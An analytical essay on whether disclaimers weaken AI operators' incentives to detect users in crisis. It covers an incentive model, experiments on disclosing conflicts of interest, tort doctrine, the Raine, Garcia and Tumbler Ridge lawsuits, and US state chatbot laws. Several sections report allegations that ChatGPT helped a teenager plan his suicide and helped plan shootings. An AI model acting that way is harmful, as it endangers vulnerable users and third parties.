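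A duty of this kind would give careful operators much of the protection that Miers and Yeh want from a shield. An unconditional shield would reduce *λ* and so reduce the reason to improve. A shield granted only to operators whose detection met a standard would work much like a negligence rule. So the two sides may disagree less about the principle than about who should set the standard and whether courts would apply it correctly.

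That second doubt is reasonable. Shavell notes that injurers tend to take excessive care when courts might misjudge how careful they were. For an operator, that could mean showing a helpline panel after every sad remark, as Miers and Yeh fear. The model doesn't capture this danger because it leaves out false alarms. An operator that is liable for missed crises but not for false alarms has a reason to flag nearly everyone.

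A duty to detect crises also wouldn't stop an operator from refusing to discuss mental health. As Miers and Yeh describe California's new law, operators must have a protocol for suicidal thoughts or halt such conversations, so they can no longer do nothing, but they may still avoid the subject. Avoiding it requires some detection, because people mention suicide in the middle of conversations about homework or work, and the software has to recognize the subject before it can refuse.

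Courts and regulators can enforce only what they can observe. Shavell gives the example of how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror, which a court can't easily observe. An investigator can easily confirm that a chatbot has a helpline panel, but needs careful testing to find out how often the panel fails to appear. A duty to have a panel could leave operators free to run a detector that misses most crises, and even a good standard gives them no legal reason to exceed it.

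### Advisers who had disclosed a conflict

Disclaimers might also make people feel less obliged to do a good job. The best-known evidence comes from *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), which studied advisers with a financial reason to mislead. Cain's doctoral dissertation of the same title describes the experiment in full.

The researchers assigned 147 students to be advisers or estimators. Estimators saw a jar of coins for about ten seconds from three feet away and earned more for accurate guesses of its value. Advisers could examine the jar closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and gave the estimator a written suggestion. Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate. The others earned more when the estimator guessed too high, and in half of these groups the estimator read about this incentive in a line of large bold type. The six jars held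 $18.16 on average.

| How the adviser earned money | Adviser's private estimate | Advice given | Estimator's guess | Estimator's average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From accurate guesses | $15.62 | $16.48 | $14.21 | $5.25 |
| From high guesses, not disclosed | $16.79 | $20.16 | $16.81 | $5.14 |
| From high guesses, disclosed | $16.95 | $24.16 | $18.14 | $6.69 |

Advisers whose conflict of interest was disclosed exaggerated what they privately believed more than twice as much as advisers whose conflict stayed hidden. Estimators discounted the advice, but not by enough. They earned $1.25 a round with disclosure and $1.59 without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

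Cain and colleagues suggested that advisers may exaggerate because they expect the estimator to discount their advice (strategic exaggeration) or because they feel that misleading someone is fairer once that person has been warned (moral licensing).

The jars were a flawed test because people tended to undervalue them, so inflated advice sometimes made their guesses more accurate. In a second experiment, 261 people either advised on or estimated the prices of four houses that had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers without a conflict of interest suggested about $204,000. Advisers with a conflict suggested $236,137 when it was hidden and $255,394 when they had to disclose it in their own handwriting. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) then examined both suggested causes.

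Later results are mixed. Sunita Sah repeated the house-price study and again found that disclosure made advice more biased. In the new study, disclosure had little or no detectable effect on the estimators, but when Sah pooled the results with those of the original, estimators were financially worse off with disclosure. *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps* (Ismayilov and Potters, 2013) found that deceptive advice was equally common with and without disclosure. Advisers in that study also didn't consider deception more acceptable after disclosing, which counts against moral licensing.

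Professional norms may explain some of the disagreement. In separate studies, Sah found that disclosure tended to increase bias when volunteers played financial advisers and reduce it when they played medical ones. Among real financial and medical professionals, it typically reduced bias. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that many of the favourable experiments made it unrealistically obvious when an adviser was lying. Real advisers can usually deny it, and may not know they are biased. Cain helped run the original experiments, so he is partly defending his own work, but the point about deniability is sound. It also applies to operators, because a contact can't tell a careless miss from an unavoidable one.

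These experiments are only an analogy for crisis detection. The advisers disclosed a motive to mislead, whereas an operator disclaims how well its software performs. The advisers could also change their advice in seconds and profited directly when it misled someone, while an operator's teams build a detector over months and save money by doing less. Strategic exaggeration has no obvious counterpart, because an operator gains nothing by making a detector worse to offset users' distrust. Moral licensing does have a counterpart, since a manager deciding whether to spend another month reducing the number of crises the detector misses might feel less urgency knowing that the operator has told people on its help page not to rely on the feature. No one has tested whether managers think this way, and clinicians who advise an operator may bring the strong professional norms that seem to reverse the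 effect.

In another experiment, reported in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy let clients rate their advisers from one to five stars and see earlier ratings before choosing an adviser. Among the 72 participants, advisers gave systematically biased advice when their conflict of interest was disclosed, but not when it was hidden. Deck and Tracy think disclosure led people to expect self-serving advice. If disclaimers similarly teach the public to expect misses, each miss may damage an operator's reputation less, and the disclaimer would reduce the part of *λ* that comes from reputation as well as the part that comes from the law.

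*Nothing to Declare* reports three experiments suggesting that disclosure can also improve advisers' behaviour when they are able to avoid conflicts of interest, presumably because they would rather have nothing to disclose. An operator can't eliminate misses, but it can reduce them. Publishing its miss rate would give it a reason to do so, whereas saying "No system is perfect" does not, because that remains true however much the detector improves.

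### What operators have done

Disclaimers have not stopped OpenAI from working on crisis detection, so they do not remove every reason to invest in it. The company announced mental health safeguards in early August 2025, after months of scrutiny according to eWeek's *OpenAI Introduces Mental Health Safeguards for ChatGPT* (2025). It outlined further plans on 26 August, and a week later OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* previewed the next 120 days, including parental controls within a month. In October the company said that work with more than 170 mental health experts had reduced unsatisfactory replies by 65% to 80% across several kinds of sensitive conversation. It introduced Trusted Contact in May 2026, stating that the feature does not replace professional care or crisis services.

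Lawsuits seem to have affected at least the timing of OpenAI's announcements. According to The Peak, a business newsletter, the 26 August announcement came hours after news that a California family was suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had played a role in their teenage son's suicide. OpenAI wrote that it had planned to say more after its next major update, but that "recent heartbreaking cases" made it important to do so sooner. That explains the timing of the announcement, but not why OpenAI did the work. The first announcement came three weeks before the lawsuit became news, and OpenAI said in September that the work was already under way. Companies have an obvious reason to say so, but a programme involving 170 experts probably built on work done before August.

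Legal pressure has continued despite new safeguards. Android Authority's *ChatGPT can now alert your 'Trusted Contact' in critical moments* (2026) mentioned earlier lawsuits in its report on the feature's launch. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* (2026) covers a mother's allegation that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. In October 2026 the legal group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits against OpenAI, one over the death of a 15-year-old. New lawsuits often concern events from before the latest safeguards, so they are poor evidence of whether those safeguards work. In a single update, OpenAI described new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health and reported the court's decision to coordinate a number of ChatGPT cases in California.

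The model helps explain why this record can't settle the question. Since *d* equals *λh* ÷ *C*, sensitivity rises if the operator bears more of the harm, if more people in danger use the product, or if detection gets cheaper. All three probably happened between 2025 and 2026. If *λ* stayed at 0.2 while the cost of detection halved, sensitivity would double from 0.12 to 0.24, and an observer might wrongly conclude that the disclaimer had not reduced it. Measuring the disclaimer's effect would require knowing what the operator would have built without it, which nobody can observe.

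The effects of lawsuits, publicity and new laws are also hard to separate. A lawsuit gets news coverage, legislators respond to the coverage, and an operator may improve its product before a law takes effect. Concern for users can also lead an operator to announce the same improvement at the same time. OpenAI's staff may have been as distressed by the reported deaths as the company said it was.

Besides, the record consists mostly of new features and better replies, which the public can see. It contains almost nothing about the sensitivity of the software behind alerts, which is the subject of the model. Public pressure could lead an operator to launch features quickly but leave it little reason to reduce misses that nobody counts. ChatGPT Health appeared more than four months after the California lawsuit made the news, and its crisis banner still failed to appear most of the time in tests.

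A court ruling on a disclaimer could provide better evidence. If a court refused to enforce one operator's disclaimer but upheld a rival's, researchers could run the same test conversations on both products before and after the rulings and see whether the first operator's number of missed crises fell faster. They would have to start testing now, because outsiders can't test the old version of a detector once the operator updates it.

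## Does a disclaimer protect the operator in court?

A disclaimer probably gives an operator some protection in a US court, but less against a claim over a death than against a claim over lost money. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether telling people not to rely on crisis detection defeats a claim over a missed crisis. The issue could arise in *Raine v. OpenAI*, the California family's lawsuit that became news hours before OpenAI's safety announcement of 26 August 2025.

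### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine died by suicide in April 2025, at age 16. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, write in their *First Amended Complaint* (2025) that he started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. They allege that the chatbot later helped him plan his death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, they also allege that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged more than 200 of his mentions of suicide.

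If that is true, the software detected the danger many times, but OpenAI didn't launch parental alerts until five months after his death. A family suing over a crisis that the software missed would have to show that a careful operator would have detected it. The Raines can argue instead that OpenAI already had the information and did too little with it.

OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it, and wrote that Adam had reported suicidal thoughts that began years before he used the product. OpenAI's lawyers also said that ChatGPT had directed him to "crisis resources and trusted individuals" more than 100 times (Insurance Journal, 2025).

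The company also blamed his "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT. According to Lawler's *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites terms of use violations*, OpenAI cited rules that bar teenagers from using ChatGPT without parental consent and bar anyone from bypassing its safeguards or using it for suicide or self-harm. The company also cited the clause in which users accept that they use the service at their sole risk, and argued that Section 230 blocks the suit. The family's lawyer called the response "disturbing", according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's 'misuse' of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide*.

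In most states, the misuse defence helps a manufacturer only if it couldn't reasonably have foreseen the misuse, but a company that runs software to look for suicidal users has foreseen that there will be some. A rule against using ChatGPT for self-harm makes sense as a ground for refusing dangerous requests, but a company that uses the rule as a defence to a lawsuit is treating the user's crisis as a breach of contract.

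The case has moved slowly since. On 3 February, the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) grouped *Raine* with similar cases and paused them until a judge was assigned. There were twelve cases at first, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that by December there were 33, all before Judge Ethan Schulman. The two sides were still disputing whether ChatGPT is legally a product.

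### Two defences that fit badly together

OpenAI has told the court both that its terms made Adam's use of ChatGPT his own risk and that its safeguards referred him to help more than 100 times. US procedure lets a defendant plead alternative defences without choosing between them. These defences also address different issues, since the terms bear on what OpenAI owed Adam, while the referrals bear on whether it was careless and whether ChatGPT caused his death.

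But a jury might find that each defence weakens the other. If ChatGPT detected a need for help more than 100 times, OpenAI will struggle to call his use unforeseeable. By offering the referrals as evidence of care, OpenAI also asks the court to treat them as a real part of the product, although under its terms users bear the risk.

OpenAI's best reply is that every referral directed Adam to help outside ChatGPT. Repeatedly urging a boy to call a helpline or talk to someone he trusts doesn't invite him to depend on the chatbot, so the referrals would be consistent with the disclaimer. How much this helps OpenAI depends on the rest of the chats. A hundred referrals would be poor evidence of a working safeguard if, as his parents allege, ChatGPT was also helping him plan. Subtracting the 100 referrals from the 200 flags wouldn't show how often the safeguard failed, because the flags count Adam's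 messages and the referrals count ChatGPT's replies.

### A dark lighthouse and an unguarded crossing

American law doesn't generally require people to protect strangers. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the California Supreme Court applied this rule to pastors who had counselled a suicidal young man, holding that counsellors who aren't therapists have no duty to refer such a person to professional help. An operator could cite *Nally* to argue that it has no duty to prevent a suicide if its chatbot merely lets users talk about their problems.

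The main counter to this argument is the doctrine of voluntary undertaking. Section 323 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), an American Law Institute summary of the common law that many courts follow, sets out the rule. It covers anyone who takes on a service, paid or unpaid, that he should recognize as necessary to protect another person. He is liable for physical harm caused by his failure to use reasonable care if that failure increased the risk or if the harm happened because the other person relied on the service.

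*Indian Towing Co. v. United States* (1955) began when a barge under tow ran aground on Chandeleur Island, off Louisiana, and its cargo got wet. The owners alleged that the island's lighthouse had gone dark because the Coast Guard inspected it carelessly. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote for a 5–4 majority of the Supreme Court that the Coast Guard didn't have to run a lighthouse there. But once it had led sailors to rely on one, it had to take care to keep the light working and, if the light failed, to discover the failure and either repair the light or warn people. The Court allowed the owners to sue but did not decide whether the Coast Guard had been careless.

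*Erie Railroad Co. v. Stewart* (1930) is closer to crisis detection. A railway kept a watchman at a busy crossing in Cleveland. One day he stayed in or near his hut and gave no warning until it was too late, and a train hit a truck in which Stewart was a passenger. Stewart knew that the crossing normally had a watchman, so he took the unguarded crossing as a sign that no train was coming. The federal appeals court upheld his award, reasoning that a railway that has taught the public to expect a watchman can't withdraw him without notice, even if no law required one. A traveller who had never heard of the watchman would probably have had no such claim, because he wouldn't have relied on the watchman's absence as a sign that it was safe to cross.

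| Service | What its absence could suggest | Who could rely on it | Notice that it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighthouse | The island isn't near | The tug's crew | Allegedly none that the light was out |
| Crossing watchman | No train is coming | Stewart, who knew about the watchman | None that he wasn't on duty |
| Trusted Contact | The user isn't in serious danger | The contact | Advice on a help page not to rely on the feature alone |
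| Claude's crisis banner | The situation isn't serious | The user | A help page that gives the interval between banners |

### Does the rule fit crisis detection?

The reliance condition is hard for most users to meet. No study has shown that people in crisis count on a chatbot to summon help, and many choose one because they think it won't. Families may express only a general trust in the product. Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son's death is the subject of one of the coordinated suits, told reporters that "we felt that our son is totally safe" with ChatGPT. A court might want evidence that a parent knew about a particular safeguard and took fewer precautions because of it.

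A trusted contact fits the rule much better. The *Restatement* has a companion rule, section 324A, for services provided to one person that protect another. For example, OpenAI offers alerts to a brother to protect his sister. If the alerts fail through carelessness and she is harmed as a result of his reliance, she or her family has the claim, even though he was the one who relied on the alerts. He would have to show, perhaps with a phone record, that he changed his habits.

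The other condition, increased risk, depends on what the careless service is compared with. Under the Institute's later *Restatement (Third)*, the risk must have risen above what it would have been without the undertaking. By that standard, a woman who would have told nobody is no worse off when a detector misses her crisis, but someone who has dropped a backup may be. In the earlier example, the backup works half the time and the system catches 40% of crises, so that person's chance of harm in a crisis rises from 50% to 60%, even if the system makes most other users safer. The test applies to the person who was harmed, so good average results wouldn't necessarily defeat the claim.

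To be liable, the operator must also have been careless. A missed crisis alone doesn't prove that, since no detector is perfect. A family would have a stronger case if a reviewer had dismissed an obvious emergency, or if the operator had known about a fault and not fixed it. An operator might also be careless if it knows that monitoring has stopped on an account, or doesn't cover the way someone now uses the product, and fails to tell the contact. That failure would resemble the one in *Indian Towing*, where a lighthouse went dark and ships weren't warned.

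#### Notice given in advance

A disclaimer matters under this rule because it affects whether anyone could reasonably rely on the crisis detection. The court in *Stewart* accepted that a railway could end its practice by giving proper notice. An operator that gives notice from the first day is in a better position than the railway was, because nobody has had time to form a habit of relying on the detection.

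The notice still has to reach the person relying on the warning and correct their belief that silence means safety. A sign at the crossing reading "no watchman after 6 p.m." would have done that. OpenAI's advice not to rely on Trusted Contact "alone" is less clear, because it seems to allow some reliance. A brother who used to phone his sister every night and now phones once a week hasn't relied on the feature alone, and could plausibly say he followed the advice.

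US nautical charts carry a similar warning that a prudent mariner won't rely solely on any single aid to navigation. A captain who ignored it might bear some of the blame for a wreck, but it would be strange to read it as permission for whoever maintains the lights to neglect them. A court might likewise treat an operator's disclaimer as a reason for contacts to keep phoning, but not as an excuse for leaving known faults in the detector. This is an inference from old cases about ships and trains, and a judge could reasonably decide that a free software feature with a published warning isn't much like either.

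### Terms of use and claims for injury

With a disclaimer in a contract, the operator asks users to give up a claim in advance or to accept a cap on damages, such as the $100 in OpenAI's terms, whereas a warning is meant to change what users do.

A disclaimer works poorly against product liability claims for injury. In *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), the California Supreme Court held that a manufacturer's liability for a defective product comes from tort law, not from the terms of a sale. The *Restatement (Third)* says that disclaimers and waivers don't bar or reduce an otherwise valid claim for harm to a person from a new product. OpenAI's liability cap is therefore unlikely to hold if ChatGPT is a product and a defect in it contributed to a death. This gives OpenAI a strong reason to argue that ChatGPT is a service, and Focal News reports that it has done so.

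Contract terms have more force in negligence claims over services, but courts still consider what kind of service it is. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), a hospital had required a patient to waive any negligence claim before it admitted him. The California Supreme Court refused to enforce the waiver because people need hospitals and have little power to negotiate with them. California courts do often enforce waivers for gyms and risky sports, sometimes even after a death. An operator would argue that its chatbot is more like a gym, while the family of someone who confided in it every night would argue that it had become more like a hospital.

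Like AI operators, alarm companies sell detection and disclaim responsibility for its failure. US courts have often enforced their caps on damages for burglary and fire, partly because customers can buy insurance. In *Sommer v. Federal Signal Corp.* (1992), a monitoring company's dispatcher had ignored fire signals from a Manhattan skyscraper after a confused phone call about whether the system was switched on. New York's highest court held that the contract protected the company from a claim of ordinary negligence but not gross negligence, and left it to a trial to decide which this was. By analogy, terms of use might protect an operator whose classifier misses a veiled hint, but not one whose reviewer ignores a series of obvious emergencies. However, *Sommer* concerned property damage, and insurance cannot make up for a death.

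The user must also have agreed to the terms. Eric Goldman, an internet law scholar, told KQED that whether a click counts as agreement often depends on the design of the screen, and that courts are "inconsistent on this issue" when a company updates its terms. Teenagers can usually cancel contracts they make. A contact who has never opened an account has not agreed to the terms, although a waiver signed by the user could affect what the user's family can recover.

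Courts have generally trusted warnings more than psychologists do. The older *Restatement* lets a seller who gives an adequate warning assume that people will read and follow it, but experiments give little support for that assumption. The comments to the newer version partly address this by explaining that a warning can't replace a safer design where one is reasonably available, because some users will miss or forget the warning. For crisis detection, that would move the argument from what OpenAI wrote on its help page to whether it could have built a better detector at a reasonable cost.

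### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The first important US ruling on a chatbot death came from a federal court in Florida. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, in October 2024, alleging that the app had caused the death of her 14-year-old son. According to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), Judge Anne Conway signed an order on 20 May 2025 dismissing Google's parent, Alphabet, from the case, along with a claim that Character Technologies had intentionally inflicted emotional distress. She let the other claims proceed, including those for defective design and negligence.

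The company argued that the First Amendment barred every claim. Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage. She also treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, such as the alleged lack of age checks and reporting tools, but not for claims about ideas expressed in conversations.

That distinction could help a family suing over crisis detection. A banner that fails to appear or an alert that never goes out is a failure of the app, not an expressed idea. A claim that the chatbot talked someone into despair is harder to separate from the content of the conversation. But one trial judge's early order doesn't bind the court in San Francisco, and Conway didn't need to decide whether any disclaimer was valid.

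No higher court will review the order. The parties told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle, and Garcia dropped the case for good in October, three days after Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy protection. The settlement terms aren't on the public docket. A settlement isn't an admission of liability, and as of 25 October 2026 Moen had found no case in which a court had held a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury.

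### Warnings on trial in Benavides v. Tesla

The Florida verdict against Tesla shows that a jury may find against a company even when it told people to stay alert and someone trusted the machine anyway. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

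Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame. It had told drivers to keep watching the road, and he had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. McGee accepted that he had been at fault, but testified that he had expected the car to warn him and brake if there was something ahead. This is a clear example of a user taking the absence of a warning to mean that the road is clear. The plaintiffs' lawyers argued that Tesla had oversold Autopilot and let drivers use it on roads it wasn't designed for.

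On 1 August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict.

The warnings may well have helped Tesla, since the jury gave the driver twice as much of the blame. But they didn't clear the company or reduce the punitive damages, which were the bulk of what it had to pay. The two people the car hit had never received a warning from Tesla or agreed to anything.

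For a missed crisis, it is less clear who would take the driver's share of the blame. An operator might blame a brother who stopped phoning the user. That would be awkward for OpenAI, because its sample message to contacts says they aren't responsible for keeping the person safe. OpenAI might instead blame the user, as it has in *Raine*, and risk angering the jury.

*Benavides* is a better guide to cases where a chatbot allegedly encouraged a suicide than to cases where it only failed to raise an alarm, because Autopilot was steering the car that hit two people. A detector that misses a crisis hasn't created the danger, so a jury might be much less willing to punish its maker.

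### A duty to warn other people

Several lawsuits concern whether an operator must warn the police when a user seems likely to attack someone. Disclaimers give the operator almost no protection in these cases because the victims never used the product. OpenAI has to argue instead that it owed the victims no duty.

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and injured dozens in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before taking her own life. OpenAI had flagged and banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 after she described scenes of gun violence. Its staff debated telling the police and decided against it, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), which draws on reports by TechCrunch and The Wall Street Journal. She later opened a second account.

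Seven families sued OpenAI in April (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT Role In Canada School Shooting*), and the number of claims later grew to 37 (Global News, *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*). British Columbia has also sued, alleging that OpenAI's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police (Law360, *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*).

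In September, *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (Proctor, 2026) reported OpenAI's first argument, that the cases belong in British Columbia. In a motion that became public on 7 December, OpenAI also denied that it has the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has when a patient threatens an identifiable person. That duty comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which a patient told a university therapist that he meant to kill a young woman, and later killed her. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist in that position must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim.

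Unlike OpenAI, a therapist knows the patient and is trained to judge danger, and in *Tarasoff* it was clear who was at risk. An operator with hundreds of millions of users would send the police many false alarms if it reported every violent fantasy. But OpenAI's staff had picked out this account and discussed alerting the police. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later wrote in a local newspaper that he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not done so. His apology makes it harder to argue that a warning would have been unreasonable, though it doesn't create a legal duty.

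The voluntary undertaking doctrine probably helps these families less than it would help a trusted contact. People in Tumbler Ridge didn't know that OpenAI was reviewing the account, so they can't have relied on the review, just as the traveller who had never heard of the watchman couldn't have relied on him. The families would do better to argue that OpenAI knew enough to owe them a duty whether or not anyone relied on its review.

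OpenAI has again cited its safeguards in its defence, telling the court that ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. It also wrote that she complained about the newer, more restrictive version, said she would switch to another AI, and then cut her use of ChatGPT by more than 90%. If so, the stricter safeguards may have worked as intended but also reduced OpenAI's chance of noticing what she was planning.

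In the suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The claim that it could not have known is harder to make in the Tumbler Ridge cases, where staff had discussed the account. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that the widow who brought the Florida suit alleges that ChatGPT helped plan the attack and argues that the First Amendment doesn't protect OpenAI.

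In April 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's ChatGPT account blocked, at least for a time, to protect his former girlfriend, who had requested the order, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. Her request was easier to grant than a claim for damages would be because she had identified herself and the danger, OpenAI had already suspended the account, and keeping it blocked put almost no burden on the company.

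### The states' suits over safety claims

State governments have sued OpenAI mainly over what it told the public. On 14 October 2026, eight attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits, following one by Florida in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) write in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims, including some aimed at parents. Texas has sued separately, alleging that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. These remain allegations, and Moen had found no ruling in any state's suit by late October.

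A disclaimer could be less useful against a state suing over a misleading claim. A family suing over a death has to show that the operator's conduct caused it, while a state often doesn't have to prove that any particular parent relied on the claim. Courts in these state cases usually look at the overall impression a company gives, and fine print elsewhere rarely excuses a bold promise. A state could point to the difference between OpenAI's announcement that "we will contact parents" and its help page, where it says it "may" do so.

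A clear disclaimer could also help an operator under consumer-protection law. An operator that stated the limits of its crisis detection beside the promise, and just as plainly, would be harder to accuse of misleading anyone. This gives operators a legal reason to move the caution from the help page to the announcement, whether or not it changes what parents do.

### Why a ruling may take years

The courts' decisions so far have mostly concerned where and when the cases should proceed. In April 2026, for example, federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a suit over a murder and suicide in which ChatGPT allegedly played a part, but he did not rule on OpenAI's terms. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that he ruled on whether a parallel state case would resolve all the claims.

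Settlements could keep courts from deciding the issue, as happened in *Garcia*. The pending cases are also unlikely to resolve it. Most of the families allege that ChatGPT encouraged the person who died or helped with planning, and a jury that believed them could hold OpenAI liable without considering what anyone expected from crisis detection. A jury that didn't believe them might decide that ChatGPT hadn't caused the death, and wouldn't then need to consider the disclaimer. The disclaimer would matter most in a case where the chatbot had responded appropriately, the detection software had missed a crisis, and a parent or contact could show that they had been waiting for an alert.

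## Which laws require detection or forbid disclaiming it?

Several US states require operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and some explicitly require detection. None of the state laws described here sets a minimum share of crises that the software must detect. European law does more to limit disclaimers. In Britain, a business can't exclude liability for a death caused by its negligence, and a new EU directive stops manufacturers from using contracts to avoid liability for defective software. Two US federal agencies consider how a company presents its product, and a disclaimer may not change their view of the product.

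### The state protocol laws

New York's companion law took effect first, on 5 November 2025. The statute, *Prohibitions and requirements* (New York State Senate, 2025), bars operators from providing an AI companion without a protocol for "reasonable efforts for detecting and addressing" suicidal thoughts or self-harm that a user expresses. When the system detects either, it must refer the user to a crisis service such as 988. The attorney general enforces the law, and penalties can reach $15,000 a day, according to Mitrani's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*.

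The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), signed on 13 October and in force since January 2026, mainly regulates what a chatbot writes and requires detection only indirectly. An operator must maintain a protocol to keep its chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol has to include referring users to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts, and software can't do that without recognizing them. Operators must also use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but the law doesn't name a method or a result that it must achieve.

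Anyone injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for $1,000 per violation or their actual damages, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. Liability can therefore depend on whether a single missed crisis is a violation. An operator could argue that it complies by maintaining a reasonable protocol, even if the protocol sometimes fails. A family could reply that the referral is part of the protocol, so each failure to refer someone who has expressed suicidal thoughts breaks the law. The operator's reading seems to fit "maintain" better, but no court appears to have ruled on the question.

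Oregon and Washington passed their laws in March 2026, and both take effect on 1 January 2027. Gluck (2026) compares them with California's in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*. Washington requires operators to implement a protocol as well as maintain one, which makes it harder to defend a bad detector by pointing to a good written protocol. Of the three states, only Oregon requires an "additional intervention" when someone keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral. The law doesn't define the term, so it is unclear whether showing the same helpline again would be enough.

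| Law | In force | Detection and response | What the operator must publish | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Article 47 | November 2025 | Reasonable efforts to detect; referral | Nothing about detection | Attorney general |
| California, SB 243 | January 2026 | Referral when a user expresses suicidal thoughts | Protocol; a state office will post referral counts reported from July 2027 | People injured by a violation |
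| Oregon, SB 1546 | January 2027 | Evidence-based detection; referral; a further step if the user continues | Protocol and yearly referral count | Private plaintiffs |
| Washington, HB 2225 | January 2027 | Reasonable methods of detection, including for eating disorders; referral | Protocol and yearly referral count | Attorney general and private plaintiffs |
| California, SB 1119 (children) | Mostly July 2027 | Crisis protocol; a parent alert or direct helpline access if the threat is credible and imminent | Child safety policy and audit summary | Public prosecutors; harmed children and their parents |

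MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counted twelve states with companion chatbot laws by June 2026, though it names only eleven, including California and New York. All of them require operators to respond to suicidal thoughts by making a reasonable effort to refer the user to help. Connecticut and Rhode Island also cover threats to other people. Arizona's governor vetoed a similar bill.

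None of the laws in the table requires an operator to alert anyone when an adult is in danger. A referral is enough, so OpenAI's Trusted Contact goes beyond what these states require.

#### California's new rules for children

California's second statute, SB 1119 or "Adam's Law", comes closest to requiring alerts. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. Under the full text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), an operator that allows children must act if it determines that there is "a credible and imminent threat" of suicide or self-harm. It can either notify a linked parent, unless doing so risks serious harm to the child, or give the child a direct way to reach 988 or a similar helpline. An operator that offers the helpline therefore does not have to notify the parent at that point.

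The duty also depends on what the operator "determines". If the software misses a crisis, the operator has determined nothing, so this part of the law doesn't require it to act. An operator with a poor detector would therefore face the duty less often. The law's other requirements, such as assessing risks before release and taking reasonable measures to reduce them, may make up for this, but California doesn't guarantee that a parent will get an alert.

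Operators must tell children with linked accounts that a parent may hear about signs of danger. This is fair to the child, though some teenagers will presumably say less. If an operator learns that a child has died or been seriously hurt by self-harm because of the conversations, it must tell a parent where practicable and keep the relevant records for at least three years. Those records could show whether the software flagged anything, which is usually the hardest thing for a family to find out.

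Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A child who suffers actual harm, or a parent on the child's behalf, can sue for damages.

### Are general-purpose chatbots covered?

Some of these laws probably cover ChatGPT and Claude, but others may not. California defines a companion chatbot as one that gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship across conversations. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) says this definition is likely to capture some general-purpose chatbots, because it doesn't require the operator to have designed the product for companionship. The exemption for productivity tools covers only bots used for purposes such as customer service or research, and people use ChatGPT for more than that. Washington's definition is similar.

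Oregon's definition is narrower. It covers only systems designed to simulate a sustained relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotional topics, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. New York's Article 47 uses nearly the same test. An operator could argue that its general assistant falls outside both laws because, although it remembers users, it rarely asks how they feel unless they bring it up. That argument is weaker for a companion app such as Replika.

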